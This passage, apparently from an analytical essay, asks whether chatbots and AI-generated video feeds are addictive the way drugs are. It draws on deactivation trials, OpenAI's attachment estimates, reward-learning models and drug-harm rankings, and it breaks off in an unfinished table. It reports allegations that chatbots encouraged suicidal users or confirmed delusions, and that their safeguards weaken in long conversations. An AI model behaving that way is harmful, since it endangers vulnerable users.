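Valium showed why researchers should also take a product away and see how people cope. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT users. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

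Mood did not get significantly worse among those who stopped for two weeks. They became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their working hours stayed about the same. Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, similar in size to those of giving up Facebook.

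If most regular users of ChatGPT were addicted, two weeks without it should have been unpleasant. But the trial could easily have missed an addicted minority. Participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have deterred people who couldn't face it, and 84 percent used ChatGPT mostly for work and other practical tasks. Among those who finished the longer period, 19 percent broke the rules at least once. The comparison group also stopped for a day, so any distress that lasted only one day would not have shown up as a difference between the groups.

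Companies have run rougher versions of this test on users without their consent. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, users reported reactions that De Freitas and colleagues compare to grief. OpenAI caused a larger protest in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how users called the newer models cold and soulless, and how OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI ended outside developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026.

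Some of the reactions were intense. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user said they were in "full grief mode" and regretted not getting to say goodbye. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning. Others in the same collection made the more ordinary product complaint that the new model reasoned badly.

These users were clearly distressed by their loss. Grief is probably a better word for this than withdrawal, though it fits a loose definition of withdrawal. Someone who craved conversation with a chatbot could still have had as much as they liked from ChatGPT or dozens of competitors. These users missed one particular character, much as people miss a friend or a dog, and we don't call that addiction. The comments also come from people upset enough to post, so we can't tell from them how many of GPT-4o's users felt this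 way or for how long.

The two events do show that a company can hurt its users by changing a companion suddenly, even if the change makes it safer. Cutting the supply of amphetamine and OxyContin raised a similar problem. A company could reduce the harm by giving notice and letting people say goodbye.

### OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent

The best-known estimate of how many people rely on a chatbot comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

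OpenAI wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then estimated that about 0.03 percent of all messages fit the worrying description. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers could change considerably as its methods improved.

Anything this rare is hard to measure. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is reliant, and that a detection method catches 80 percent of reliant users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 0.18 percent of all users, and more than half of those flagged would not be reliant. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when they rated the chatbot's replies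 in sensitive conversations.

The figure could also be too low. Someone who spends six hours a day writing stories with a chatbot might never express any attachment to it, and someone who confides in it every few weeks could be missing from a one-week count. More importantly, emotional attachment is not the same as addiction. A widower who looks forward to his evening chat may be attached without being addicted, and a student who can't stop role-playing may feel no affection for the software. The 0.15 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how many users show one warning sign, and it would be a mistake to use it as a transition rate.

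### People who call themselves addicted

The number is much higher when people describe themselves. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet as a group they did not score as dependent when given questionnaires designed to measure dependence.

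Their explanations account for much of the gap. They described using a chatbot constantly, handing tasks over to it and finding it more efficient than doing the work themselves. Many worried that their own abilities were fading. Losing those abilities could be a serious harm, especially for a student, but relying on a chatbot in this way is closer to depending on a car than on heroin.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked for people with more severe problems. They searched 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Where they could identify a main type, it was one of three:

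- **Escapist role-play (125 entries).** The user gets lost in stories with invented characters and prefers them to real life.
- **Pseudosocial companionship (86 entries).** The user treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist.
- **Epistemic rabbit holes (13 entries).** The user can't stop pursuing questions and ideas.

Role-play was the most common type, although public concern has focused on romance and friendship. Role-play resembles compulsive gaming or daydreaming more than a relationship. In 22 of these entries, the writers described struggling with excessive daydreaming, which a chatbot could make more vivid. Shen and colleagues think all three types depend on what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. If they are right, making a chatbot less affectionate would do little for role-play users, the largest group.

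Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. They included constant preoccupation (55 percent of those entries), conflict with other parts of life (32 percent), failed attempts to cut down (23 percent) and bad feelings when the user couldn't use the chatbot (19 percent). One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and reported that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Two users dreamed about relapsing.

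Some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction exists as a distinct problem. Both Shen and Milton cite a 2025 critique, which Milton and colleagues attribute to Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux. The three critics argue that there is too little evidence of harm or impairment among users, and that borrowing criteria from drug addiction risks turning ordinary behaviour into an illness. A person can think about a chatbot all day, as people think about a new boyfriend or a novel they are writing, and still manage work and friendships well.

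Shen and colleagues present the posts they collected as an answer to the sceptics, and some posts give plausible accounts of impairment, such as neglected schoolwork and an inability to enjoy anything else. But the researchers searched for people who already used words like "addiction", so the sample can't show how common the problem is. No clinician interviewed the writers to find out whether depression or something else had come first. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown chatbots to impair a meaningful share of users, but the claim that it never happens would be weaker.

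The lack of evidence is also partly due to a lack of research, as it was with amphetamine in 1937. Clinical interviews with a random sample of heavy users, repeated over a year or two, would do much to settle the dispute.

### What the lawsuits allege

The claims made in court are much more serious than any these studies could test. Besides Florida's suit against OpenAI, families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has combined several of the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These are allegations, and combining the cases for efficiency is not evidence for or against them.

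The complaints raise two separate issues, harmful advice and dependence. In the first, a chatbot allegedly encourages a suicidal person, for example, or confirms a delusion. In the second, the chatbot's design allegedly draws someone into compulsive use that damages their life. Either can happen without the other, since a person could receive dangerous advice in their first conversation, or lose a year to role-play in which the chatbot never wrote anything dangerous.

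Many vulnerable people talk to chatbots, whether or not they are addicted. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for emotional attachment happens to be the same. The two figures measure different things, though some people are in both groups.

Dependence can still make harmful advice more likely. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night has more chances to receive a bad reply, and may have fewer friends who would notice something was wrong. Safeguards have also tended to weaken as conversations get longer. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. People who have such conversations often are the most likely to encounter the remaining failures.

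Chat logs could reveal which mechanism was involved in these cases, because they record what the model wrote, how long the person used it each day and whether they had tried to stop. A death that followed dangerous advice should count as harm from chatbots, but as harm from *addiction* only if compulsive use helped to cause it.

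## Video generated for one viewer, and whether it could act like a drug

In a generated feed, AI would make each video for one viewer and use that viewer's reaction to decide what to make next.

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) calls video generated for one viewer "digital heroin". It is a position paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it argues for a view and doesn't present a new experiment. Today's feeds choose from existing videos, but a generator could respond to a pause or a rewind by producing a new one within seconds. If the company trains it to maximise engagement, it will produce whatever keeps that viewer watching. Khraishi and colleagues expect compulsive use on an unprecedented scale, with adolescents among those most at risk.

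They want governments to control such systems much as they control addictive drugs, especially for minors. Their proposals include an official label for addictive systems, audits, age-based protections and features designed to make it harder to keep using them. Meta accepted some similar measures in its settlement with the states. These proposals could be sensible even if the comparison with heroin is wrong.

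### How much generating adds to choosing

Relying on human-made videos may not hold a large platform back very much, although Mahari and Pataranutaporn thought it was holding TikTok back. In a simple model where the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand random videos would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before. A platform with billions of clips already has something very appealing for most people, if its software can find it. A video generator would help most with unusual tastes that few people make videos for, and it could also make things nobody has thought of filming.

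The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a stronger case in a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. Because a neural network produces the video, engineers can calculate how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect a score, adjust them all to raise it, and repeat the process. The score could be time spent watching, clicks on advertisements or the dilation of the viewer's pupils. Karpathy expected this to be far more powerful than any earlier method of holding attention.

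One difficulty is that the viewer isn't part of the network, so nobody can calculate how changing one of the network's numbers would affect a person's pupils. The company would need a second model to predict people's reactions, like the reward model Chai trained for its chatbots. Such a model is most reliable for clips similar to those people have already watched. A generator trained hard to maximize the predicted score will tend to produce clips that the model overrates, and the company will need new reactions to correct it. Someone who watches 20-second clips for two hours supplies only 360 reactions a day. The company could pool data from millions of viewers, so the need for new reactions would slow its progress but not stop it.

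### What exists and what is still a forecast

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software chooses clips using each viewer's reactions | Standard on short-video apps |
| People make clips with AI and share them in a feed | Exists |
| AI writes text for one person as they read | Exists, in chatbots |
| Companies personalise AI video for individuals | Exists in advertising |
| A mass-market feed generates video for each viewer within seconds | Forecast |
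| A company trains that video generator directly on engagement | Forecast |

The personalised AI video advertisements in Kumar and Kapoor's research, described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, are less advanced than they sound because people put a lot of work into making them. Personalisation may have attracted clicks because it was new, in which case the effect could fade as such advertisements become common. Mahari told Pondering AI that AI could certainly personalise text and images, but described video as "eventually maybe".

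The best-known feed of AI video was OpenAI's Sora app, which launched in September 2025. Meta had recently released a similar product called Vibes, according to Daily Sabah's *AI video tools could deepen social media addiction*. Sora's users could scan their faces, put themselves in generated clips and scroll through other people's clips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, according to iAfrica, but by January they had fallen 45 percent. OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app, and did so on 26 April, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

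OpenAI closed Sora because the app used a lot of computing power that the company wanted for other work, not because people found it too addictive. A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

Sora's decline is weak evidence against the idea that endless AI video is irresistible, because downloads measure how many people start using an app, and those who already had Sora could have been watching more and more. People also made its clips to share with others, so Sora never tested a feed generated for one viewer. Sora's cost may be more important than its decline. A conventional feed sends out stored files very cheaply, but a generated feed has to compute every second of video for each person. That could make serving each user two hours of video a day unprofitable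 for now, though computing usually gets cheaper.

### Miro and the chronic misery objection

A short story posted on an online forum before Sora's launch imagines where this might lead. Its main character, Miro, joins a video app called NetMe because his friend Yindi sends him a good clip. He is soon watching four hours a day. NetMe has an AI rewrite its ranking software many times an hour, and average use rises to about eight and a half hours a day. Yindi, who has lost her work, meets Miro for a drink and plans to ask if she can stay with him. Their phones interrupt them, and they leave without finishing their drinks.

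Miro doesn't enjoy NetMe much. The software keeps most of his clips only "interesting enough", because people who get a perfect feed log out and never come back. Sometimes it shows him a video urging him to quit, then rewards him for staying with an excellent clip. Most of the damage in the story comes from better ranking of clips that people have made, increasingly with AI, since NetMe doesn't generate its own videos. The author thought this could happen within two years without human-level AI.

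One commenter had expected something more apocalyptic, but Miro doesn't die or go mad. He spends his days irritated, watches videos and loses touch with people, which the commenter saw as chronic misery. The commenter added that many people in history have lived with an injury or trauma they never got over. They also compared social media to a city, which has dangers but offers things that people can't get elsewhere. The author agreed about the benefits, but replied that misery is worth preventing even if it has always been common.

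The commenter was right that Miro's life is a much milder outcome than heroin addiction. The author's reply matters more if many people end up like Miro. We can't learn from the story whether they will, and it is more useful as a description of how compulsive use might work without pleasure.

### How the brain learns from surprise

The comparison with heroin depends partly on how people learn from rewards. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. The neuroscientist David Redish illustrates it with a soda machine in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021). If you pay for one can and get two, the error is positive and you'll be more eager to use the machine again. If you get nothing, the error is negative. If you get the one can you expected, the error is zero and you have nothing to learn, though you can still enjoy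 the drink.

In the simplest version, each experience moves the expected value part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose the reward is worth 10 points, the starting value is 0 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first error is 10, so the value rises to 2. The second error is 8, and the value rises to 3.6. After 20 rewards the value is 9.9, and the error has almost disappeared.

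The firing rate of brain cells that release dopamine behaves much like the error in this formula. According to the review *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (2015), a surprising reward makes these cells fire strongly, while an expected one changes their firing little or not at all. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, their firing drops below its normal rate. With experience, the burst of firing moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, such as a light before a drop of juice, so a burst of dopamine is a poor measure of pleasure.

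### A dopamine signal that learning can't cancel

Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) applied this theory to drugs. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the reward. Redish represented this with an extra signal, *D*, that learning can't remove. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error becomes

error = the larger of (reward − old value + *D*) and *D*

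The error can never fall below *D*. The table continues the earlier example, with *D* set to 1 for the drug.

| Number of rewards | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 27.9 |

The two rewards look similar at first, but the natural reward then levels off at 10, while the drug's value keeps rising by 0.2 with every dose. A small extra signal, *D*, is enough to cause this. In one of Redish's simulations, it was a fortieth of the ordinary reward. As the drug's value rises, the user becomes more likely to choose it over better things and less sensitive to its price.

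Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really rises forever, because the brain adapts to drugs. In a version of the model where dopamine became 1 percent less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite, but the results were otherwise similar.

A video has no chemical to supply *D*, so it could never act like a drug if this model fully explained addiction. But the review *Disordered gambling* points out that the model seems to give drugs a unique power to cause addiction, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people are addicted to slot machines.

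### What happened in the rats

Researchers could test Redish's model with an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then starts turning on a light at the same time as the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because it already expects food after the tone and so has no prediction error to learn from. Under Redish's model, cocaine always produces an error, so a rat given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light too.

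In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking. A later experiment by Marks and colleagues also went against Redish's model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model even a small dose adds value, but the rats responded as if the remaining lever had become less valuable.

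Redish partly defends the model by pointing out that most animals that take drugs don't become addicted. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues found normal blocking in most rats that received nicotine, but not in those that responded to it most strongly. The same rats showed normal blocking with food. These results fit the model if it describes only addicted animals, though the evidence would be more convincing if researchers could identify those animals in advance and get the same result with other drugs.

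Rats' choices also depend on how researchers offer the drug. When each reward requires more lever presses than the last, rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when they can choose between levers for cocaine and saccharin, most take the saccharin. The minority that choose cocaine are the same rats that will cross an electrified floor to get it.

The most direct test used an opioid instead of cocaine. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one tone predicted sugar and another predicted remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid. They recorded how individual dopamine cells responded to both tones. If drugs cause a runaway dopamine signal, the remifentanil tone should have produced a larger response. They found no significant difference in 21 cells, even though the rats would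 work harder for the drug than for sugar.

Opioids had changed the rats' brains in another way, making their dopamine cells respond more strongly than those of untreated rats to the tone that predicted sugar, and even to a tone that predicted nothing. All the rats were male, and cocaine may work differently. Still, the result makes it doubtful that heroin is addictive through the mechanism in Redish's model, so a video wouldn't need to copy that mechanism to be addictive.

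Redish has since moved to a broader theory, in which addiction is a symptom with several possible causes. A person may act from habit, care too little about the future or have false beliefs about what a drug will do. None of these requires a drug to produce an extra dopamine signal.

### Eight men and a tank game

A 1998 brain-scan study seems to connect screens and drugs more directly. The review *Internet and Gaming Addiction* describes how Koepp and colleagues scanned eight men aged 36 to 46 while they steered a tank in a video game for money, and while they rested. The men received raclopride, a slightly radioactive substance that attaches to some of the same receptors as dopamine. When the brain releases more dopamine, less raclopride can attach because fewer receptors are free. Less raclopride attached during the game than at rest. According to *Molecular and Functional Imaging of Internet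 Addiction*, the drop was larger in the men who played better.

The change was about as large as after an injection of amphetamine or methylphenidate, the stimulant in Ritalin. *Internet and Gaming Addiction* calls this a finding of "immense significance" and concludes that gaming is biochemically comparable to taking drugs.

That conclusion goes much too far. The men didn't take amphetamine during the experiment, so the comparison depends on results from other people at particular doses. A larger dose could have had a much larger effect. Amphetamine also acts throughout the brain and body for hours. Even if a game and an injection release similar amounts of dopamine in one region for a while, their other effects can be very different.

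The scan also can't show which part of the experience mattered. Playing the game involved winning money, moving a control and learning a skill, and resting involved none of these. *Changes in Striatal Dopamine Release Associated with Human Motor-Skill Acquisition* found less raclopride binding in one brain region while people were learning a motor skill than after they had acquired it, so binding can be lower during an activity that few people would compare to a drug. A raclopride scan averages over many minutes, so it can't detect the split-second bursts that carry prediction errors.

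A later study with another tracer gave weaker results. *The effects of ecstasy on neurotransmitter systems*, a review, reports that binding fell by 7 to 17 percent in four brain regions after eight people with no recent ecstasy use played a video game. The fall was statistically significant in only one region. In nine former ecstasy users, the changes ranged from a fall of 6 percent to a rise of 1 percent. Both studies were too small to give a reliable estimate of how much dopamine a game releases.

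Results from games may not apply to video. In *Just watching the game ain't enough*, researchers scanned 11 men who played a tank game and also watched a recording of one, with the same money at stake. The brain's reward circuit responded more strongly to wins and losses when the men played than when they watched. Scrolling through videos is closer to watching, though a feed that responded to every glance might become more like a game.

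### Wanting without liking

Research by the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson gives a better reason to take generated video seriously. They found that wanting a reward and liking it, which usually go together, depend on partly separate brain systems.

Berridge and Robinson studied this in rats, which show pleasure and disgust in their faces. Changing the rats' dopamine signals affected how strongly rewards drove their behaviour, but not their expressions of pleasure. Changing their opioid signals did affect those expressions. Redish notes a similar result from early experiments in which people could stimulate their own brains electrically. The stimulation they were most driven to repeat wasn't always the most pleasant.

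Berridge and Robinson argue that drugs can increase wanting without making the experience more enjoyable. Wanting can also change suddenly, without new learning. Someone hungry or stressed may find a familiar cue much harder to resist than they did an hour earlier. The "value" in Redish's equations is closer to wanting than to liking, so a drug's value can keep rising after the pleasure stops increasing.

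This makes Miro's behaviour easier to understand. A feed could keep him watching without ever making him happy. Similarly, slot machine players told Schüll that they no longer cared about winning. The four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of the same pattern.

Heroin, however, acts on both systems. A writer who had been addicted to heroin and cocaine explained in a 2026 DT Next essay that heroin mimics the brain's natural opioids, which produce the feelings of warmth and safety people get from close relationships. The writer feared that AI companions might appeal to the same need, but knew of no published brain scans testing this. If the fear is justified, "digital heroin" is a better name for a companion chatbot than for a video feed, which seems closer to a slot machine.

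### Could novelty keep prediction errors alive?

A generated feed could surprise its viewer forever, but those surprises probably wouldn't keep raising the feed's learned value the way the extra signal does in Redish's model. Suppose 30 percent of clips are worth 10 points and the rest are worth nothing. The viewer's expectation settles around 3, so each good clip produces an error of +7 and each bad one an error of −3. The errors continue, but they average out to zero, so the learned value stops rising. Novelty doesn't change this, because someone who gets a new clip with every swipe soon expects one.

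The value could keep rising if the clips kept getting better. With a learning rate of 0.2, a feed that improved by 0.1 points per clip would stay about half a point ahead of the viewer's expectations. A generator might have an advantage here over a stock of human videos, because a company could keep improving it for each viewer. But there is presumably a limit to how good a 20-second video can be, and once the clips stopped improving, the error would shrink to zero.

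The brain might also learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Redish noted that dopamine cells respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. If bad clips counted half as much as good ones in the example above, the expected value would settle at about 4.6 instead of 3, so the viewer would permanently overvalue the feed by about half. Redish and colleagues later proposed a similar model of gambling, in which wins raise the value of a bet but losses lead the gambler to decide that the situation was different. A viewer might likewise assume that a dull clip has no bearing on how good the next one will be.

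An overvaluation of that kind could waste a lot of time, but it has a ceiling, unlike the drug's value in Redish's model. Existing feeds and slot machines could produce it too. A generated feed could plausibly be more compelling than TikTok because of its constant novelty, but there is little reason to expect the feed to act like a drug that gains value with every dose.

An experiment could check whether this is right. Researchers could randomly assign adults to three feeds with the same interface for several months:

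- AI video generated for them
- AI video generated for someone else
- A conventional ranked feed of human videos

The second group would show whether personalisation matters or whether AI video is compelling in general. Each week, participants would rate how much they enjoyed the feed and state the smallest payment they would accept to go without it the next day. Some of these offers would be carried out to give people a reason to answer honestly. If the feed behaves like a natural reward, the payment people ask for should level off as they get used to it. If wanting keeps growing instead, the payment should keep rising among people who watch the most, even as their enjoyment stays flat or falls.

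Redish's model also implies that paying people to abstain should work less well as addiction develops. Researchers could test this by paying people for each hour they cut, as Allcott and colleagues did. In each group, they could make the offer to some people after one month and to others after six, so that an earlier offer didn't affect anyone's response. It would be a warning sign if the response after six months was much weaker in the first group than in the other two.

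Habit has to be tested separately. After long training, some rats keep pressing a lever for food that researchers have since taught them to find sickening, because they are pressing from habit rather than to get the food. A similar test for people would fill a feed with clips that the viewer has already rated as boring. Someone who still scrolled for as long as usual would be acting mostly from habit, and making the videos less appealing would do little to help them stop.

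The trial would have to be large, because averages can hide a badly affected minority. If 2 percent of viewers lost control of their viewing, a group of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them. Researchers would also need to monitor viewers and withdraw the feed from anyone it was harming. Brain scans could help explain the results, but only if they compared generated video with ordinary video in the same people. Koepp's study compared playing a game with lying still, so it could not provide that comparison.

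## The harms compared in numbers

A product can hurt people who never become addicted to it, as thalidomide did, and people who never use it, as secondhand smoke does. The formula *N* × *t* × *h* covers only addicted users, so it needs two more terms:

total harm = *N* × *t* × *h* + *N* × (1 − *t*) × *u* + *e*

As before, *N* is the number of users in a year, *t* is the share of them who are addicted and *h* is the average harm to each addicted person, compared with how they would have fared without the product. The new terms are *u*, the average harm to a user who isn't addicted, and *e*, the harm to everyone else. If the product does users who aren't addicted more good than harm, *u* is negative.

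Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, similarly describe total harm as harm per use multiplied by the amount of use. They also explain why addictiveness and harm can't simply be added together. Policymakers worry little about a harmless substance that people can't stop taking, like water, or a deadly one that nobody wants, like arsenic, and multiplying gives a low total for both.

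The terms also affect one another. People avoid a drug they know to be deadly, so a rise in *h* can reduce *N*, perhaps by enough to lower the total. This effect is weaker when the harm is slow or hard to notice.

### How many people who try a drug become addicted

The usual source for transition rates is a survey reported in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994). Between 1990 and 1992, interviewers asked 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54 about their drug use, but asked only 4,414 of them about tobacco. The researchers counted someone as dependent if they had ever had at least three of nine signs, such as failed attempts to cut down, for a month or repeatedly over a longer period. Dependence in this sense is close to what most people mean by addiction.

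| Drug | Share of people who had used it | Share of users who became dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 31.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% |
| Other stimulants, such as amphetamine | 15.3% | 11.2% |
| Sedatives and tranquillisers | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% |
| Prescription painkillers | 9.7% | 7.5% |

Tobacco's ranking above heroin is uncertain. So few people in the survey had tried heroin that its true addiction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 34 percent. The survey also missed prisoners and people who had already died of an overdose, and both groups probably included many people addicted to heroin.

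For medicines, a "user" was someone who had taken the drug without a prescription, taken more than prescribed or taken it for another purpose. This may explain why the stimulant rate is well above the rate in 1970, when most amphetamine users were patients and roughly 3 percent were addicted. Rates can also differ between similar medicines. People taking amphetamine were 2.2 times as likely to have a use disorder as people taking methylphenidate, another ADHD medicine, according to Epocrates' *Rising concerns over prescription stimulant misuse among U.S. adults* (2025).

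Newer estimates show how much the rate depends on time since first use. A 2011 study by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, used a large survey of American adults to estimate the chance of becoming dependent at each point. The first column below comes from *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*, which cites earlier research.

| Drug | Dependent within 1 year | Within 10 years | Over a lifetime |
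|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | no figure | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 1% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 5.5% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 1.5% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The share of new drinkers who become dependent within a year is less than a twentieth of the share who eventually do. The one-year figures are also uncertain. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* cites a study in which 3.9 percent of new cannabis users became dependent within about 12 months, more than double the figure in the table.

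The lifetime rate for nicotine is also twice the 1994 survey's rate for tobacco. Anthony and colleagues counted only people who had become dependent by the time of the interview, when many were still young, while the later study projected the risk over a lifetime. The two studies may also have defined users differently.

The choice of users matters as much as the choice of period. About 2 million Americans took methamphetamine in 2019, and 1,048,000 had a use disorder, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. That is 52 percent of the year's users, but it would be a far smaller share of everyone who had ever tried the drug. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) covered only people who used a drug at least weekly. All of these rates can be correct, provided that *N* and *t* refer to the same people. A yearly total needs the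 number of people who used the product that year and the share of them who were addicted, not a lifetime transition rate.

### Why feeds and chatbots have no comparable rate

Nobody has done the equivalent of the 1994 survey for social media or chatbots. Researchers would have to interview a random sample of everyone who had ever used a product, including those who had given it up, and apply an agreed definition of addiction, which doesn't exist yet for either product.

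The estimates of social media addiction, which run from 2 to 25 percent, cover only current users. They leave out people who were addicted and later quit, which makes them too low as transition rates. They also leave out people who tried an app briefly and lost interest, which makes them too high. We can't tell which error is larger.

Chatbots may also be too new for most cases to have appeared. ChatGPT is only four years old, and evidence from alcohol and nicotine shows that most cases can appear after the first ten years of use. Chatbots and social media apps also keep changing, while heroin is the same chemical it was in 1990. Instagram had no endless feed of short videos in 2012, so even a perfect lifetime rate for Instagram would mix several products together.

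### Ranking drugs on a single scale

Some researchers ask experts to score drugs directly instead of estimating each term. In 2010 the British psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues ranked 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to users and seven to other people. For each kind, the experts gave the worst drug 100 points and scored the rest in proportion. They decided how much each kind of harm should count and added up the weighted scores. Alcohol scored highest with 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

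Caulkins and colleagues found a serious flaw in these totals. By their reading, the panel scored harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for the whole of society. Tobacco's total was 26 points and the total for GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, was 19, though Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. Both drugs scored 37 for harm to users, so the difference in user numbers affected only the scores for harm to others.

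The British panel may not have meant to score harm this way. When a panel led by Broman (2025) repeated the exercise for the United States, some members wanted to score severity and number of users separately. The facilitator, Lawrence Phillips, told them that earlier panels had considered both together. If the British panel did take the number of smokers into account, its equal scores for tobacco and GHB are even harder to defend.

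The weights raise a different problem, because evidence can help a panel judge how many deaths a drug causes but can't establish how many deaths are as bad as a given amount of crime. Broman's paper accepts this and suggests consulting the public. *The concept of drug harms* is more dismissive, calling such scores "just some panel outcome". It compares the experts to experienced scuba divers, who may know a lot about diving but have little idea how often divers get hurt.

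Nutt replied to his critics that the approach "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress, 2011). He has a point, since governments already put each drug in a single legal class, usually with less thought. The results are also fairly stable. The American scores correlated at 0.87 with the British ones for the drugs both panels ranked, and reasonable changes to the weights did not alter the top of the American list.

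| Drug | Score, United States |
|---|---|
| Fentanyl | 90 |
| Methamphetamine | 84 |
| Heroin | 82 |
| Alcohol | 73 |
| Prescription opioids | 46 |
| Tobacco | 35 |
| Benzodiazepines | 30 |
| Prescription stimulants | 21 |

However, experts in different countries may agree because they share impressions. Smoking kills several times as many Americans as all drug overdoses combined, yet tobacco's score was well under half of fentanyl's. One reason is that no single kind of harm could add more than 8.1 points out of 100, however many people the drug killed. These scores are therefore a poor way to compare the size of two crises, and adding a feed or chatbot to the list would not fix that. Caulkins and colleagues recommend a table that keeps each kind of harm separate, which at least lets readers see where one product is worse than another.

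### A tempting match

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If 0.15 percent of them show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, that is 1.8 million people. About 2 million Americans abused amphetamine around 1970. The similar counts don't establish that the two problems are equally large, because signs of emotional attachment aren't equivalent to drug abuse.

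That would be wrong, most obviously because people can show a sign of attachment without being addicted. Not everyone who abused amphetamine was addicted either, so neither group in the comparison consists only of addicts.

The two figures also come from different populations. Two million people were about 1 percent of Americans in 1970, while 1.8 million are about 0.02 percent of the world's population today. An epidemic that affected the same share of Americans now as in 1970 would involve about 3.3 million people. The gap is even larger as a share of users, since about 20 percent of amphetamine users abused the drug.

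Even the 1.8 million is uncertain. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate in October 2025, which put the original figure at about 1.2 million people. The 1.8 million comes from applying the same percentage to 1.2 billion users, which assumes that the newer users resemble the older ones and that changes to the model have had no effect. OpenAI had also just retrained the model to discourage emotional reliance when it published the estimate, which might have reduced the share. However, the estimate covers only one company and one week, so it may understate the total.

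### How harmful would a digital product have to be?

A more useful calculation works backwards from the drug and gambling cases to *h*. It needs a common unit for deaths and for damage to people who survive, such as the year of healthy life. Someone who dies at 40 but would otherwise have lived to 80 in good health loses 40 healthy years, while someone whose life is 30 percent worse for a year loses 0.3.

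| Case | Loss among the living | Loss from deaths | Healthy years lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
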